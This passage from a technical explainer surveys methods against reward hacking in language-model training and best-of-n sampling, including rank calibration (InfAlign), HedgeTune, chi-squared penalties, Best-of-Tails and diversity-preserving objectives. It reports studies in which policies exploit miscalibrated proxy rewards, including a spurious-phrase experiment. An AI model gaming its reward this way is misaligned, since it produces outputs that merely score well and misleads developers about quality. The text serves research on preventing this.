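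An ensemble of reward models needs no extra labels, but the developer has to train several models and run all of them on every output. The spread of their scores measures how much the reward depends on random choices in training, but it doesn't reveal a bias in the data.

### Ranks in place of scores

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean replacing each output's score with its rank among the reference policy's outputs, with ties counting half. To estimate this rank, they draw 100 outputs per prompt from the reference policy before training and compare each new output's score with those 100 scores.

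Replacing each score with its rank among the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt removes differences of scale between prompts and reward models, because applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the ranks unchanged. When there are no ties, the reference policy's outputs have evenly spread ranks on every prompt. KL-regularised training on the ranks then maximises the chance of outscoring an output from the reference policy, minus the KL penalty.

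Ranks don't measure correctness. On a prompt where every answer is wrong, the least bad answer still gets a rank near 1. If a reward model scores all answers between 0.02 and 0.03, converting those scores to ranks spreads them across the full range from 0 to 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation similarly magnifies small differences. Balashankar and colleagues plot scores against ranks for ten prompts as evidence that reward models are "typically miscalibrated". But a perfectly accurate score could also fail this test, because the true quality of answers need not be evenly spread.

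The method can also adapt training to how people will use the model. If users will draw four outputs and keep the best, occasional excellent outputs matter more than consistently decent ones, so Balashankar and colleagues train on exp(10u), where u is the output's rank. To guard against an attacker who draws several outputs and keeps the worst, they use a negative exponent. Compared with the best existing methods, win rates improved by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries with the best of four, and by up to 5% for harmlessness with the worst of four. A larger reward model, which matched human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the outputs. Ranking the reference outputs took about 29% of total training time.

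The exponential transformation makes errors at the top more dangerous, because with exp(10u) the top tenth of the ranks accounts for 63% of the reward's range. The small sample gives some accidental protection. Every output that beats all 100 reference outputs gets the same rank, so training doesn't favour one of these over another. This also means that an excellent output can get the same reward as a merely unusual one.

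In an experiment by Balashankar and colleagues, calibrated reward models seemed less prone to reward hacking, but something other than the conversion of scores to ranks must account for this. The researchers added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the worse response had the phrase. The calibrated models more often gave the better response the higher score. The conversion alone could not have caused this because, as the researchers prove, it doesn't change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher.

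### Stopping sooner

The simplest change to the optimiser is to make it optimise the reward less, by raising β or stopping training early. Either method avoids the decline but keeps only the gains made before it, and a reward such as Wahi's proxy B produces no such gains.

Choosing when to stop takes some measurements of true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a method for best-of-n called HedgeTune, which needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It estimates the calibration curve by rank, Q(u), and looks for the n at which further increases bring no gain:

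∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the derivative of best-of-n's average true reward with respect to n. The method can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(u/β). Here the condition is that the covariance between true reward and rank is zero, which is the covariance rule again. The developer pays only once for the true scores, which could come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every output.

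To test the idea, the researchers built a proxy reward that was miscalibrated only at the top. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, the true reward from ordinary best-of-n eventually fell as the number of draws increased. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

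They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, the tuned methods kept it at its peak. The best setting ignored the proxy if it conflicted with the gold reward throughout.

Hedging removes only part of the damage because every version still gives more weight to higher scores. In the earlier example, score equals true reward except that the top 1% of outputs are worthless. HedgeTune would choose n = 9 or 10 there, for an average true reward of 0.81, while a rule that discarded the top 1% and took the best of the rest could get close to 0.99. The labels HedgeTune uses would be enough to find such a rule, since they trace out the calibration curve. In the test with 60,000 responses, unrestricted recalibration could have repaired the proxy completely,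 because the researchers had made each true reward a fixed function of the proxy score. With real reward models, the curve is noisier and varies between prompts, so choosing one number is safer than recalibrating every score.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs

The KL penalty for concentrating on a rare output is surprisingly small. In Wahi's example, a policy that always produces output e has a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.53 units of reward. The same policy has a χ² divergence of 199, because χ² depends on the probability ratio, while KL depends on the ratio's logarithm.

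Replacing β KL with λχ² changes the shape of the best policy. Setting the derivative equal for all outputs, as in the derivation of the tilted posterior, gives

π(y)/π₀(y) = max(0, (r(y) − ν)/(2λ))

where the threshold ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight now grows linearly with the reward, and outputs that score below the threshold disappear.

With linear weights, as long as λ is high enough for every output to keep some probability, the average true reward equals its starting value plus Cov(R, r)/(2λ), with the covariance taken over the reference policy's outputs. So if proxy and true reward are positively correlated before training, lowering λ within this range raises the average true reward. Under the KL penalty, lowering λ helps only while the covariance stays positive among the outputs that the policy currently produces, and a developer can't check that in advance.

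With Wahi's proxy A, the true reward under the χ² penalty rises from 0.31 as λ decreases, reaching 0.65 at λ = 0.15, where the model stops producing output a. It peaks at 0.76 near λ = 0.04, higher than the KL penalty's peak of 0.67, but still falls towards 0.10 as λ decreases further. The χ² penalty can't prevent the damage from proxy B, because always producing the common output that proxy B overscores has a χ² divergence of only 1.

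*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposed this penalty for training. The paper defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation that holds under the reference policy and breaks down under optimisation. It reports that the penalty worked better than a KL penalty in four settings, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to sampling. Its method, *inference-time pessimism*, draws many outputs and selects among them with linear weights, so the model needs no retraining. Both methods assume that the reward is reasonably accurate on the reference policy's own outputs. If ε is the root mean squared error on those outputs, the average error after optimisation is at most ε√(1 + χ²). Hsu and colleagues' analysis includes a similar bound.

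Pessimistic selection gives up some gains when the reward is good. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues on school and competition maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 draws, it avoided the decline but soon stopped improving. Their method, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two penalties for each prompt, using nearly linear weights when many outputs score close to the maximum and nearly exponential weights when few do. They report that it reached higher true rewards than pessimistic selection and avoided the collapse of best-of-n.

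The comparison may understate how well pessimism works. The formula that Hsu and colleagues give for it makes the weight proportional to r/λ, with no threshold, so λ cancels when the weights are normalised. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the resulting policy is exactly best-of-2, whatever λ is. A baseline built that way would stop improving early, whereas the full χ² solution lets the developer make selection as strong as they like.

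Best-of-Tails needs no true rewards and adds almost no computation to best-of-n, but its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws. The shape of the score distribution can also be misleading, because many outputs near the maximum may all be correct, and a single output far above the rest may be one that the reward model has overrated.

### Keeping several high-scoring outputs

Other changes to the objective aim to stop the policy from settling on one output. GX-Chen and colleagues use their ratio formula to make all good outputs equally probable in the target. They give each output above a chosen quality threshold a reward of a constant minus β log π₀(y), which cancels the differences in prior probability. If one correct solution was fifteen times as probable as another under π₀, then at β = 0.1 the rarer one gets 0.27 more reward, and the two become equally probable in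 the target. The change adds almost no computation, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the original scores of outputs above it no longer affect the target.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Ordinary training updates a common outcome more often than a rare one, and the division cancels this advantage. In an idealised model with one adjustable number zᵢ per outcome, training then follows

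rate of change of zᵢ = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards)

This is zero when each outcome's probability pᵢ equals its share of the total reward. In a small grid world with four equally good goals, GRPO settled on one, while the scaled version found all four. The scaled version's distance from the intended distribution was about a tenth of GRPO's, but in a larger, four-dimensional grid it was only about 30% lower than GRPO's.

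The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. This adds little computation, but it only helps if outcomes repeat. If all eight outputs in a group are different, each has a frequency of one in eight, and the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number. Developers would then have to count similar outputs as one outcome, for example when they share a final answer. Making probability proportional to reward also suits problems with few outcomes better than open-ended writing. An answer with a reward of 1 gets only 2% of the probability if there are 1,000 other answers that each score 0.05.

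In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) preserve diversity in how a model solves problems. Before training, another language model generates several approaches to each question, and the policy trains on all of them. An extra term in the objective keeps any one approach from improving much faster than the others. They prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration once the reward gap between approaches is large enough relative to β, which agrees with the ratio formula. On maths, science and coding benchmarks, they report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines, whose accuracy dropped abruptly late in training. Their rewards came from automatic checks of the answer, and by their account the collapse can happen even when those checks are right.

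All three methods spread probability over the outputs with high rewards, including those whose high rewards are mistaken. Assigning probability in proportion to Wahi's proxy A gives output e 32%, up from 0.5% under the reference policy. The average true reward is then 0.45, below the 0.67 that the tilted posterior reaches at its best temperature.

Giving every distinct passing answer the same probability can be even worse. In the earlier example, 90 of 1,000 outputs are correct and pass, while 45 are wrong and pass, so conditioning on a pass gives 67% accuracy. But if the 90 correct outputs are copies of three answers and the 45 wrong ones are all different, equal probabilities give an accuracy of 3 out of 48, or 6%. Wrong answers often vary more than correct ones because there are usually more ways to be wrong.

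Diversity keeps good outputs available for a better check to find. If a policy always produces output e, a later reviewer has nothing to choose from. Under proportional shares, output c, the best of the five, has a probability of 25%, so it appears at least once in eight draws 90% of the time. A user or an accurate verifier could then pick it out, though this second check would be what corrects the error.
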